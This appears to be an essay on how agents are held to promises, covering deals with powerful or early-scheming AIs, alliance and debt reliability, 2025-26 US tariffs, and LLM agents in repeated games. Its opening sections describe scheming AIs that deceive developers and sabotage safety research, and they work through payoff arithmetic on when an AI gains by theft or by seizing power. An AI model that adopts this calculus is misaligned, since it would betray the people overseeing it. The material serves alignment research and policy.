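### What might hold a stronger AI to a deal

Economists have long studied what restrains rulers whom nobody can punish. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies three of their answers to a superintelligence with goals its makers didn't intend. Rulers may have to compete for subjects who can leave, they may gain when a territory they expect to keep prospers, and they may need lenders to trust them. In a simple model, Thompson finds that an acquisitive superintelligence refrains from taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions".

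In a numerical version of the prosperity argument, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 can seize 500 once or collect 40 a year in tax. The tax is worth 40/0.05 = 800, so the ruler prefers it. But if machines could replace the subjects and yield 60 a year, seizing the 500 and installing the machines would be worth 500 + 60/0.05 = 1,700. If the ruler is an AI, its restraint lasts only as long as people produce something it can't get more cheaply without them. Competition for subjects can also restrain a ruler, but only if there are several powers of comparable strength. Even a ruler that leaves people enough to go on working may break every specific promise it made to them.

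Another approach is to give AIs something to lose before they become powerful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that present law puts people and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking first, whatever the other does. Salib says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI with no cooperative options can only act uncooperatively. He and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that many small trades make peace more valuable to both sides.

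Suppose an AI could steal 50, with a 60 per cent chance that people would catch it and shut it down. If it can't own anything, honest work earns it nothing and theft is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20, so it steals. If it can keep wages of 10 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, its honest future is worth 100. Theft is then worth only 0.4 × (50 + 100) = 60, because the AI keeps its future wages only if it isn't caught, so it works honestly instead. The same reasoning applies even to an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, since it can spend its wages on paperclips.

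Once the chance of getting caught falls below one in three, theft again yields more than work. As supporters of AI rights point out, people become less of an obstacle as they lose influence, so AIs will have less reason to harm them. But AIs will also have less reason to trade with them, and whatever people own will be easier to take. A negotiated peace may then be little better than extortion. In the example of the two states, the declining one gets between 10 and 30 out of 100 in next year's peace.

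If many AIs have similar strength, each may defend property rights because its own property could be taken next. This protects people only if the AIs can't easily agree on rules that cover themselves and leave people out. The case for using legal rights to keep the peace is therefore strongest while people still control the courts and AIs still depend on them.

Exchanging things in small steps limits how much either side can lose at once, but it doesn't work well when the thing exchanged is power. Suppose people hand over control in ten equal steps, and the AI has promised to stop at 60 per cent of everything. Each step raises its chance of seizing the rest by 10 percentage points, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. After six steps, an attempt is worth 60 per cent of everything on average, the same as keeping the agreement. If people take a seventh step by mistake, or underestimate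 the AI's chances by 10 points, the AI does better by attacking.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could solve this by building a third that both understand and trust, and gradually transferring power to it. People couldn't check such a system well enough to take part.

### Deals with AIs that are still weak

An AI with little chance of taking over may be easier to make a deal with. In *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed that developers should pay such AIs to reveal that their goals differ from those the developers intended. A schemer is an AI that hides such goals and works against its developers' safety measures. It counts as early if it has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

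An early scheming AI's power is declining because more capable successors will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. These successors don't exist yet, so they can't agree in advance to reward it, but people can. In return, the AI could demonstrate how it deceives its developers, stop sabotaging safety research and point out weaknesses in the company's security.

Stastny and colleagues suggest paying the AI through a foundation whose trustees would have a legal duty to represent the AI. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for establishing whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement. The AI would also have a stake in people remaining in control, since otherwise the foundation might never pay. The scheme relies on outside enforcement, so neither side has to value promises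 for their own sake.

How much people would have to offer depends on what the AI wants and how far it trusts them. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, gives an example in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. If people sincerely offer half of all future resources, there might be a 50 per cent chance that they follow through, and the AI might halve that to 25 per cent because it can't be sure its evidence is genuine. The offer is then worth 12.5 per cent of the total to the AI, enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success but not one with a 15 per cent chance. Finnveden hesitates to recommend such a large offer.

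He is more optimistic when AIs have different goals and struggle to coordinate. For example, if 20 AIs together have a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and each is equally likely to end up in charge, each expects 2.5 per cent of the total. An offer of 12 per cent to whichever one exposes the plot is worth 3 per cent to an AI that thinks it has a one in four chance of being paid. A single united AI would turn this offer down.

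Finnveden also roughly estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover would fall if a leading company promised 10 per cent of its shares for payments to AIs. He multiplied guesses about how likely AIs are to scheme, how likely they are to accept the offer and how much their help would matter, and got a fall of about 0.14 percentage points. He warns against taking the number at face value, and since it is a product of several guesses, it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

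The AI's promises are hard to trust as well. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* compares what people might buy from the AI and favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. The AI can give evidence of misalignment in a single conversation, and people can often test it at once. A promise not to take over must bind nearly every copy of the AI for a long time, and the AI's values may change during that time. People may also have trouble judging whether the AI's safety research is its best work.

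Payment can also create bad incentives. Transformer points out that if a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme to have evidence to sell. Selling it may also be a bad deal for the AI, because its developers may then retrain it or withdraw it from use.

### Whether an AI can trust people

An AI that gives up its secrets first has to rely on people to keep their side of the deal later. It has good reason to doubt them, because developers control most of what it sees and often test it in invented situations. They can also erase its memory of a negotiation and start again, using what they learned the first time. No law protects it from fraud. Even if somebody gave the AI the password to a bank account with money in it, people could take the money back. A company might also promise it a share of the distant future, which the company doesn't own.

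These doubts may be smaller for the AIs that pose the most risk. Finnveden argues that an AI that developers could deceive perfectly would probably pose little risk of a takeover. An AI that can tell truth from falsehood is more dangerous, but it is also better able to recognise a genuine offer.

Companies could make real offers to AIs easier to recognise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* recommends that companies never deceive AIs about deals, reserve a string of text for honest messages, and compensate AIs that suffer for having helped them. If only one offer in a hundred is real, an AI that can't tell them apart should put the chance of payment at 1 per cent. If every real offer carries the string and only one fake in a thousand does, an offer with the string is real about 91 per cent of the time.

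Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. The company would place honest statements between special tags, block users from typing the tags, log every use and publish a report each quarter. It would also keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every model it had deployed, so that it could compensate the models later. The draft states an intention to compensate AIs but doesn't firmly promise to, because Forethought hadn't yet worked out the details.

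Honesty toward AIs would limit some useful research. Developers learn how AIs behave by putting them in many different false situations, but every fake deal makes a real one less believable. Finnveden would still allow most of these tests, including false opportunities to seize power, and would rule out only those that closely resemble a genuine offer.

Developers' record so far is mixed. In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving the researchers, along with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and that the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objections to Fish. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Claude would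 do more for a larger payment, or that it believed it would get one.

Finnveden praises the researchers for keeping their main commitments but notes that the original prompt made false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude. He also criticises an earlier experiment in the "sleeper agents" study of models with hidden behaviour, in which nobody followed through on an offer even when the model confessed. Keeping a $4,000 promise is a start, but it provides little evidence about whether a company would hand over a tenth of its shares.

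Ordinary users make promises to AIs too. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to people who offered it $2,000, and some of them never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this because they think nobody should make a deal they don't plan to keep, whoever or whatever the other party is. They hold this view even though they think ChatGPT probably isn't sentient and expect a superintelligence to break its own promises.

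## Reliability in alliances and trade between states

For centuries, governments have made promises to one another that no court could force them to keep. Their records on alliances, tariffs and debts are therefore the largest natural test of whether agents do better by keeping their promises.

### How often allies keep their promises

An alliance is a written promise to fight beside a partner, stay neutral, refrain from attacking it or consult it in a crisis. Researchers usually measure reliability by finding wars that triggered a treaty's obligations and checking what the ally did. The first such studies, in the 1980s, found that allies honoured only about a quarter of their alliances.

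Earlier studies treated nearly every ally that stayed out of a war as having broken its word, whatever the treaty required. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, instead read the terms of each treaty, since many apply only to certain enemies or regions and some don't require anyone to fight. By this measure, allies kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and the end of the Second World War.

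Later estimates are lower. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that allies had honoured 50 per cent of commitments overall, 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. The figure for defence pacts alone was 41 per cent. The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two-thirds over the past two centuries, based on updated data and different coding rules.

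Measures of alliance reliability therefore depend heavily on what counts as keeping a promise. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for Norway's defence research institute, noticed that in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data the United States had not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. One supposed failure came in 1958, when Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan, an American ally. The US Navy escorted supply convoys to the islands, and no invasion followed. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count this as a failure because American forces never joined the fighting, although it is doubtful that the treaty covered those islands.

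A deeper problem is that attackers choose which alliances to test, so the alliances that deter best are the least likely to appear in the data. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm, with a 95 per cent chance that the ally would fight, and 20 are shaky, with a 40 per cent chance. On average, an ally would fight 84 per cent of the time. But if attackers challenge half of the shaky alliances and one in twenty of the firm ones, there will be ten wars involving shaky alliances and four involving firm ones. Allies will then fight in about eight of the fourteen wars, or 56 per cent.

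Counting only wars also misses governments that leave an alliance before anyone calls on them. Kimball and Alatassi (2009) counted 66 broken alliances in *Previous commitments & future promises*, and only 15 of them ended in breach during a war. A maximiser that expects trouble has good reason to leave early.

Recorded breaches of alliances look like the work of maximisers. Kimball and Alatassi summarise a study by Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun of two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A change in one member's military power raised the risk of an opportunistic breach by 152 per cent, and a new alliance with an outsider raised it by 128 per cent. This fits the earlier argument that shifts in power undermine agreements. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds also found that major powers often broke their promises to minor ones, while minor powers tended to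 keep theirs.

Democracies appeared more reliable in the same research, but Nieman and Gibler, writing for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, found that democracies are no more reliable than other states after accounting for how dangerous their surroundings are. Democracies tend to be in peaceful regions, where allies seldom have to make sacrifices for each other.

### What violators pay

If reputation works between states as it does between traders, a government that breaks its word should find fewer allies or get worse terms. In *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), Gibler studied pairs of states and found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones. Crescenzi and colleagues found a similar result in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), using data from 1816 to 2000 and letting the effect of a past violation fade over time.

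The penalty looks small if every violation counts the same. The appendix to *How International Reputation Matters*, by LeVeck and Narang, reports models based on 4,794 observations, each covering one state in one year. Every past violation reduced a state's odds of gaining an alliance that year by about 10 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. After adjustment for the time since the state's last new alliance, the reduction was about 6 per cent and could easily have been due to chance.

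LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue that other governments judge a violation by its circumstances. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and the state then breaks an alliance. If this happens in a calm period, when 5 per cent of reliable states and 40 per cent of unreliable ones break theirs, the observer should think there is an 89 per cent chance that the state is unreliable. If it happens in a general crisis, when 40 per cent of reliable states and 60 per cent of unreliable ones break theirs, that chance is only 60 per cent.

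They therefore weighted each violation by how unusual it was at the time. Malta's one violation, in 1987, gave it a score of 81, while Mali's one violation, in 1960, gave it a score of 6. With this measure, the link between past violations and fewer new alliances was clear. The coefficient implies that the odds of gaining an alliance would be about half as high for a state with Malta's score as for one with Mali's, although rounding in the published table means the ratio could be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. The penalty faded over about 15 years. In a smaller sample, the penalty was no longer statistically significant once the model included both outside threats and the time since the last violation.

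Kimball and Alatassi found no sign that states which break alliances struggle to find new allies. Among 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950, 17 of the 18 that had broken an alliance later joined another, compared with 31 of the 42 that hadn't. But in their unpublished conference paper they tested only whether a state ever found another ally, which was not hard in the age of large Cold War blocs. Germany, France, Italy and Russia all broke several alliances between 1919 and 1989, yet few governments could ignore any of them, and an unreliable ally with a large army may still be worth having.

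States that have violated past alliances may instead face stricter terms in new ones. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, found that partners of past violators wrote more precise treaties, linked them to other issues and set up more joint military institutions. She expected this mainly when members had similar power and each relied on the other's help. These safeguards cost money and limit freedom of action.

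A state can also protect itself by adding allies. If its only ally has a 60 per cent chance of coming to its aid, the state has a 40 per cent chance of fighting alone. With three such allies that decide independently, the chance falls to 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, tested whether governments spread their risks in this way, using 71 violations between 1919 and 1989 and 602 cases in which a state gained an offensive or defensive alliance. Each past violation made it about 4 per cent more likely that the new alliance would have several members instead of two. Including past violations improved the model's fit by only one percentage point, so reputation has little influence on the form an alliance takes.

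Unreliable members also tended to bring more military strength to these larger alliances. Narang and LeVeck compare such members to risky bonds, which investors buy only if the return is high enough.

Public opinion may reinforce the penalty. In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo found that an unreliable partner lowered South Koreans' trust in an alliance agreement and made them want less military integration. Less integration makes an alliance easier to leave but less effective in war.

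### Whether observers look at the past at all

Some political scientists doubt that governments judge each other by past conduct. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. One of his cases is Berlin, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines between 1958 and 1961 and let them pass. If backing down destroyed credibility, Western officials should have stopped taking him seriously. Press found that they took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet military power grew.

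Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) gives a psychological reason to doubt that reliability improves a state's reputation. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. When an ally stands firm, its partners are pleased and conclude that it had no choice, so it gains no reputation for loyalty. When it lets them down, they may conclude that it is weak. If Mercer is right, a state can lose by being unreliable but gains little credit for being reliable.

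Both books are mainly about resolve, meaning willingness to fight, which is different from keeping agreements. A government can be willing to fight and still have a long record of broken treaties. This is one reason Gibler studied alliances. A treaty sets out in advance what a state has promised, so others can compare its conduct with its promises.

Crises are also a poor place to look for the effects of reputation. If a state is known to be firm, rivals challenge it only when they have a special reason to think it will give way this time. Its reputation may already have had an effect before the crisis, by deterring other rivals. War on the Rocks's *When the world's at stake* makes this case and reports that states that acted irresolutely were more likely to face new challenges than states that showed resolve. That is still a correlation, and weakness could explain both why a state backs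 down and why it is challenged.

The evidence is consistent with governments judging allies by their past conduct as well as their power and interests. Governments can see an ally's army and trade links but not how it weighs a promise that is hard to keep, which they can partly infer from how it has acted before. When power and interest already make the ally's choice obvious, its record adds little.

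### Why allies may not want unconditional loyalty

In *What Allies Want* (2020), Iain Henry questions the assumption that allies always want their protector to stand by its other allies. He distinguishes loyalty, which means supporting an ally whatever it does, from reliability, which other allies judge by whether the protector's conduct serves their own interests. Allies fear abandonment, but they also fear entrapment, in which their protector's other commitments drag them into somebody else's war.

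Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 in an attack, and its protector is certain to prevent that loss. The alliance is then worth 5. If the protector is just as loyal to a reckless third state, and that loyalty has a 10 per cent chance of drawing the first state into a war in which it would also lose 100, the expected loss is 10, so the first state would do better without the alliance.

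Henry's main case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and 1955. American officials worried that failing to defend small islands near the Chinese coast would make other allies doubt the United States. Several of those allies, including Australia and Britain, were much more worried that the United States would start a war with China over the islands, and its restraint reassured them.

*Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities*, published by the International Security Studies Forum, describes research on how West Germany and other US allies responded to the Vietnam War. Allies often oppose their protector's distant wars because they fear that the cost will leave it unable or unwilling to defend them.

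If a treaty excludes wars that an ally provokes, the protector can refuse to fight in one and still be trustworthy, because it has broken no promise. Many treaties limit the circumstances in which they apply, which also makes the protector more predictable to its other allies.

### Why low tariffs may not be enough

In trade, a government can lose business because it might break its word, even if it never does. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a factory that makes goods for export. The factory would earn 12 a year, starting now, at today's low tariff, but only 2 a year if the tariff rose permanently. The firm's discount factor is 0.9, so these incomes are worth 120 and 20 today.

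If the low tariff is certain to last, the firm builds now, because that gains it 120 − 100 = 20, while waiting a year and then building is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tariff will rise permanently next year. Building now is still profitable, at 12 + 0.9(0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 20) − 100 = 11. But the firm does better to wait, because it can then avoid building if the tariff rises. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2. In this example, any chance above about 3 per cent would delay the factory.

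The delay comes from the uncertainty more than from the expected cost. A known tariff that permanently cut the firm's income to 11.1 a year would reduce the value of building by the same amount, from 20 to 11. But the firm would then learn nothing by waiting a year, so waiting would be worth only 9.9 and the firm would build at once.

Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão measured this effect using China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. The United States had charged China its normal low tariffs since 1980, averaging about 4 per cent by 2000. But it had to renew them every year, or the average would have risen to about 31 per cent. During the 1990s the House of Representatives voted three times to end the low tariffs, though they never lapsed. After China joined the WTO, the United States made them permanent.

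Since American tariffs themselves hardly changed, Handley and Limão could look for the effect of removing the threat by comparing industries according to how far their tariffs would have risen. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), they found that exports grew more in industries that had faced larger threatened increases, especially where entering the American market required a large investment that firms couldn't recover. They estimate that the reduced threat accounts for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. For American consumers, the gain was equivalent to a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

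The comparison between industries is strong evidence that the threat mattered. The exact share is less certain, because it depends on a model of how firms decide to export. George Alessandria and colleagues argue that much of the growth after 2001 was a delayed response to the original 1980 tariff cut, because firms took decades to build up their business.

Portuguese exporters already had largely free access to the European Community's market for industrial goods when Portugal joined in 1986. Handley and Limão found that more Portuguese firms began exporting there once membership made that access secure.

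The workshop couldn't predict what its seller would do, because that depended on offers the workshop couldn't see. Similarly, an exporter in the 1990s couldn't predict whether the US Congress would keep tariffs low, so it cut back its investment, even though the low tariffs stayed in place after every vote.

### Countries that borrow

Government debt is a simpler promise than an alliance, because anyone can see whether a payment arrived. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz examined three centuries of lending and found that investors charged new borrowers more than established ones with good records, and that the difference shrank as new borrowers kept paying.

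Investors also considered circumstances, as governments seem to do when they judge allies. During the Great Depression, most Latin American governments defaulted, and investors expected Argentina to do the same. When it kept paying, they thought better of it. Fear of losing British trade might explain only the payments to British creditors, because Argentina also paid American ones, and the United States had much less commercial power over it.

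A good repayment record can lower a state's interest rate considerably. Suppose lenders need an average return of 5 per cent and recover nothing after a default. They will charge 7.1 per cent if the chance of default is 2 per cent, and 16.7 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The reliable borrower gains by avoiding the damage that a default does to its economy, and by being able to borrow when lenders refuse others. The lower rate alone doesn't leave it better off, as with the venture that needed a partner's investment.

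States that default can borrow again, but on worse terms. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch (2013) studied debt restructurings between 1970 and 2010. When creditors' losses were about 22 percentage points larger (one standard deviation), the country's interest rates were about 1.5 percentage points higher a year later and still about 0.7 points higher after four or five years. Countries in worse trouble may both impose larger losses and remain riskier afterwards, so reputation probably explains only part of the difference.

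### American tariffs in 2025 and 2026

The United States is a recent test case because it has repeatedly changed its tariffs and its signals to allies since January 2025. Economists led by Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello of the Federal Reserve measure trade policy uncertainty by how often American newspapers discuss it. Their index, which goes back to 1960, reached a record high in April 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country and then paused many of them a week later.

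In earlier work, they compared firms that discussed such uncertainty on investor calls with firms that didn't, allowing for the tariffs each industry faced. Firms that became more uncertain invested less. They estimated that the rise in uncertainty in 2018, which was much smaller than the rise in 2025, lowered American business investment by 1 to 2 per cent.

The effect is much harder to isolate in 2025 than when China joined the WTO, which removed the threat of higher tariffs without changing the tariffs themselves. In 2025, tariffs rose along with uncertainty. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that the average American tariff rose from about 2.4 per cent in January to about 17 per cent by the autumn. A boom in spending on data centres also held up total investment, so national figures can't show how many other projects firms postponed.

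Uncertainty about tariffs didn't reduce trade at first, because importers rushed to buy before the tariffs took effect. According to the first official estimates, the American trade deficit reached a record 140.5 billion dollars in March 2025 and fell to 61.6 billion in April. The March figure alone is therefore a misleading guide to how tariff threats affect trade.

Exporters then turned to other markets. According to Chinese customs data, China's exports to the United States fell by about 20 per cent in 2025, while its total exports rose by about 5.5 per cent. Canada sent about 76 per cent of its exports to the United States in 2024 and about 68 per cent in May 2025. High tariffs would cause shifts like these even if everyone knew the tariffs were permanent, so the figures don't measure the effect of unpredictability.

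Governments diversified as well. In January 2026 the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded another with India, while Canada and China agreed to lower some tariffs on each other's goods. American policy gave these governments a reason to hurry, but the tariffs were not the only cause of the EU agreements, because the EU had been negotiating with Mercosur since 1999 and had first opened talks with India in 2007.

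### What the threats won

Some partners made large concessions. In July 2025, Japan, South Korea and the EU accepted a general American tariff of 15 per cent without retaliating. Japan also promised 550 billion dollars of investment and South Korea 350 billion, and the EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. These terms were unusually one-sided, and supporters of Trump's approach can fairly say that ordinary negotiation hadn't produced anything like them.

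It is less clear that unpredictability won them. Before each deal, Trump had named a specific tariff, 25 per cent for Japan and South Korea and 30 per cent for the EU, to take effect on 1 August. A completely steady government could have the same effect with a definite threat and a deadline, if it had a huge market and the target depended on it for defence. As with the madman theory, the target must also believe that giving in will make it safer.

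The EU seems to have made concessions partly to gain predictability. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the deal by saying it would bring stability and predictability to businesses. An agent can thus create uncertainty and then win concessions for removing it, but how much others concede depends on whether they think the deal will last.

In January 2026, Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, although six of them were EU members covered by the July deal. The European Parliament suspended work on approving the EU's concessions. Trump withdrew the threat within a week. He may have gained something in talks about Arctic security, but the threat delayed concessions he had already won.

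In February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. The administration then introduced a temporary tariff under another law. Trading partners that had made concessions in return for relief from tariffs that turned out to be unlawful had to decide whether to keep their promises.

Threats also failed against some targets. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the trial of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. A Brazilian court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and in November the United States exempted Brazilian coffee, beef and other foods. China answered American tariffs with its own and restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In October the two governments agreed a one-year truce, with concessions on both sides. Countries that could retaliate,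 or whose courts or voters wouldn't yield on an issue, did better than we would expect if intimidation worked.

### Allies that began to doubt

American signals on security also changed. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it for about a week. In June, NATO members agreed to spend 5 per cent of their national income on defence and related items by 2035, up from the old target of 2 per cent. NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would reach the old target in 2025, compared with three in 2014.

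American presidents had asked allies for decades to pay more for their own defence, and doubt about American protection probably helped persuade them to do it. Allies have little reason to pay if they believe their protector will come whatever they do. A protector can correct that by making its protection conditional, just as a seller can reasonably refuse to deliver to a customer who never pays.

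Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is another explanation, since European defence spending was already rising fast before Trump returned to office. The countries closest to Russia have increased theirs the most, which suggests that fear of Russia matters at least as much as doubt about the United States.

Some of the new defence spending reduces American influence. In May 2025 the EU created a 150 billion euro loan fund for buying weapons. Generally, no more than 35 per cent of the component costs of a weapon bought with these loans may come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries. Allies that spend more because they doubt American protection are also preparing to manage without it. The United States may have got its allies to spend more but lost some of the orders, although the EU had already been trying to favour its own arms industry for years.

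### Deals that leave no record

All these data cover only agreements that states actually made. A government that expects a partner to break its word may never propose a treaty, so the honouring rates in the alliance studies cover only states that others trusted enough to sign with. These rates probably understate the harm a bad reputation does, because they omit states whose reputations kept them out of alliances.

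Governments also choose what to promise. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. If two allies would both fight a common enemy with or without a treaty, we can't infer from their compliance whether either would keep a promise that went against its interests. To identify a trustworthy state, researchers would need cases in which breaking the alliance was clearly in the state's interest, and governments rarely reveal what they expected to gain.

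Tariff threats are selected in a similar way. If a president mainly threatens countries that are likely to give in, his success rate will look higher than it would against countries in general. A count of concessions also leaves out the factories that firms didn't build and the trade talks that partners held with other countries instead. These losses may take years to appear. In Handley and Limão's study, the effect of removing a threat on exports appeared over five years, and the alliance penalty that LeVeck and Narang measured lasted about fifteen years.

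## How AI agents behave in repeated games

Unlike researchers who study governments, those who study AI agents can choose how much an agent gains by cheating, decide what each agent knows about its partner and run the same game thousands of times. Most recent experiments use LLM agents, which are large language models set up to act for themselves or for a client.

### Four arrangements compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements that in theory let even selfish agents cooperate. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a common pot, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name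 a price and whoever names the lower one gains at the other's expense. Most match-ups ran three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

In single rounds with no added arrangement, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and did worse as a result. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, GPT-4o scored −0.13 and the others scored between about 0.09 and 0.14.

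The table gives the average score under each arrangement. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round with one partner | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | New partner each round, whose last three rounds are visible | 0.32 | Not calculated |
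| Reputation, detailed | The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published rule move for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When the games were repeated, selection raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99, so the models that spread were those that cooperated with one another. But they were all trying to maximise their own points, and most of their stated reasons were about their own payoffs and the other side's likely response. The result supports the theory that patient maximisers can cooperate, but it gives little evidence about whether any of these models would keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it.

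Three runs per match-up are too few to compare particular pairs of models, so only the averages over many games provide much evidence. The population started with only six models, and a different starting mix might have led to a different final population.

### Why reputation did worse than repetition

In theory, reputation can support full cooperation in these games, just as repetition can. One reason it didn't is that many models defected before any player had a record. In the common-pot game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds. They then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

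A bad start between fixed partners damages only their relationship, but it spreads when players change partners. Suppose half of the players defect in the first round, and everyone then defects against anyone with a defection on record. A player keeps a clean record only by meeting other clean players, so a quarter of players are clean after the second round and about one in sixteen after the third.

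The detailed records could have prevented this by showing that a player had defected only against defectors, but the models did slightly worse with them. The models did better when the visible history was shorter, which suggests that they struggled to draw the right conclusion from a long list of moves.

Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record at all. This gives a maximiser little reason to keep a good record. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 point immediately and stays on record for three rounds, and a partner's cooperation is worth 2 points. With an 80 per cent chance of each further round, defecting loses points overall only if it lowers later partners' chance of cooperating by more than about 26 percentage points. If later partners cooperate with 30 per cent of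 players with no recorded defection and 10 per cent of known defectors, the difference is only 20 percentage points, so a maximiser does better by defecting.

### Why one good contract is often enough

Contracts worked best, and they required little of most players. Each model proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect if everyone accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the contract makes a player that defects against a cooperator transfer 1.5 to the cooperator. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 1.5 and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 1.5. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does, so even a model that couldn't have written the contract can work out how to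 play under it.

Bad proposals do no harm if the voters don't choose them. If each proposal has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 84 per cent with two proposals and 94 per cent with three. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Mediation required more understanding from the players. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate their move to the mediator even when the mediator's rule was good.

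The experiment enforced every contract perfectly and free of charge, unlike real courts. Even so, contracts didn't protect every cooperative player. Claude earned an average of 0.56 with contracts, while the non-reasoning Gemini earned 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to the models that occasionally defected. The gap narrowed once selection had made those models rare.

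### When a good name does bring cooperation

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more favourable picture of reputation. In the study, models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The researchers first told each model that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The partner then followed either a generous or an extortionate rule, and a picture of its face showed joy, regret, anger or no emotion after each round.

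Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 180 matches. They cooperated 62 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42 per cent of the time with partners who had a bad one. The partner's actual conduct mattered much more. The models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent of the time with extortionate ones.

These rates are enough to show that generous partners earned more. The payoffs per round were 7 for defecting against a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating with a defector. A partner facing 91 per cent cooperation therefore gets at least 4.7 a round, even if it never defects, while one facing 18 per cent gets at most 3.7, even if it always defects. So the newer models rewarded reliable partners, at least over 20 rounds.

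An earlier generation (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with 702 matches each) also responded to reputation and conduct. They cooperated 55 per cent of the time with partners showing cooperative emotions and 44 per cent with partners showing competitive ones. Emotion had no clear overall effect on the newer models. Ignoring emotional displays seems sensible, because Robert Frank's argument for trusting emotions relies on their being hard to fake, and a program can display any expression.

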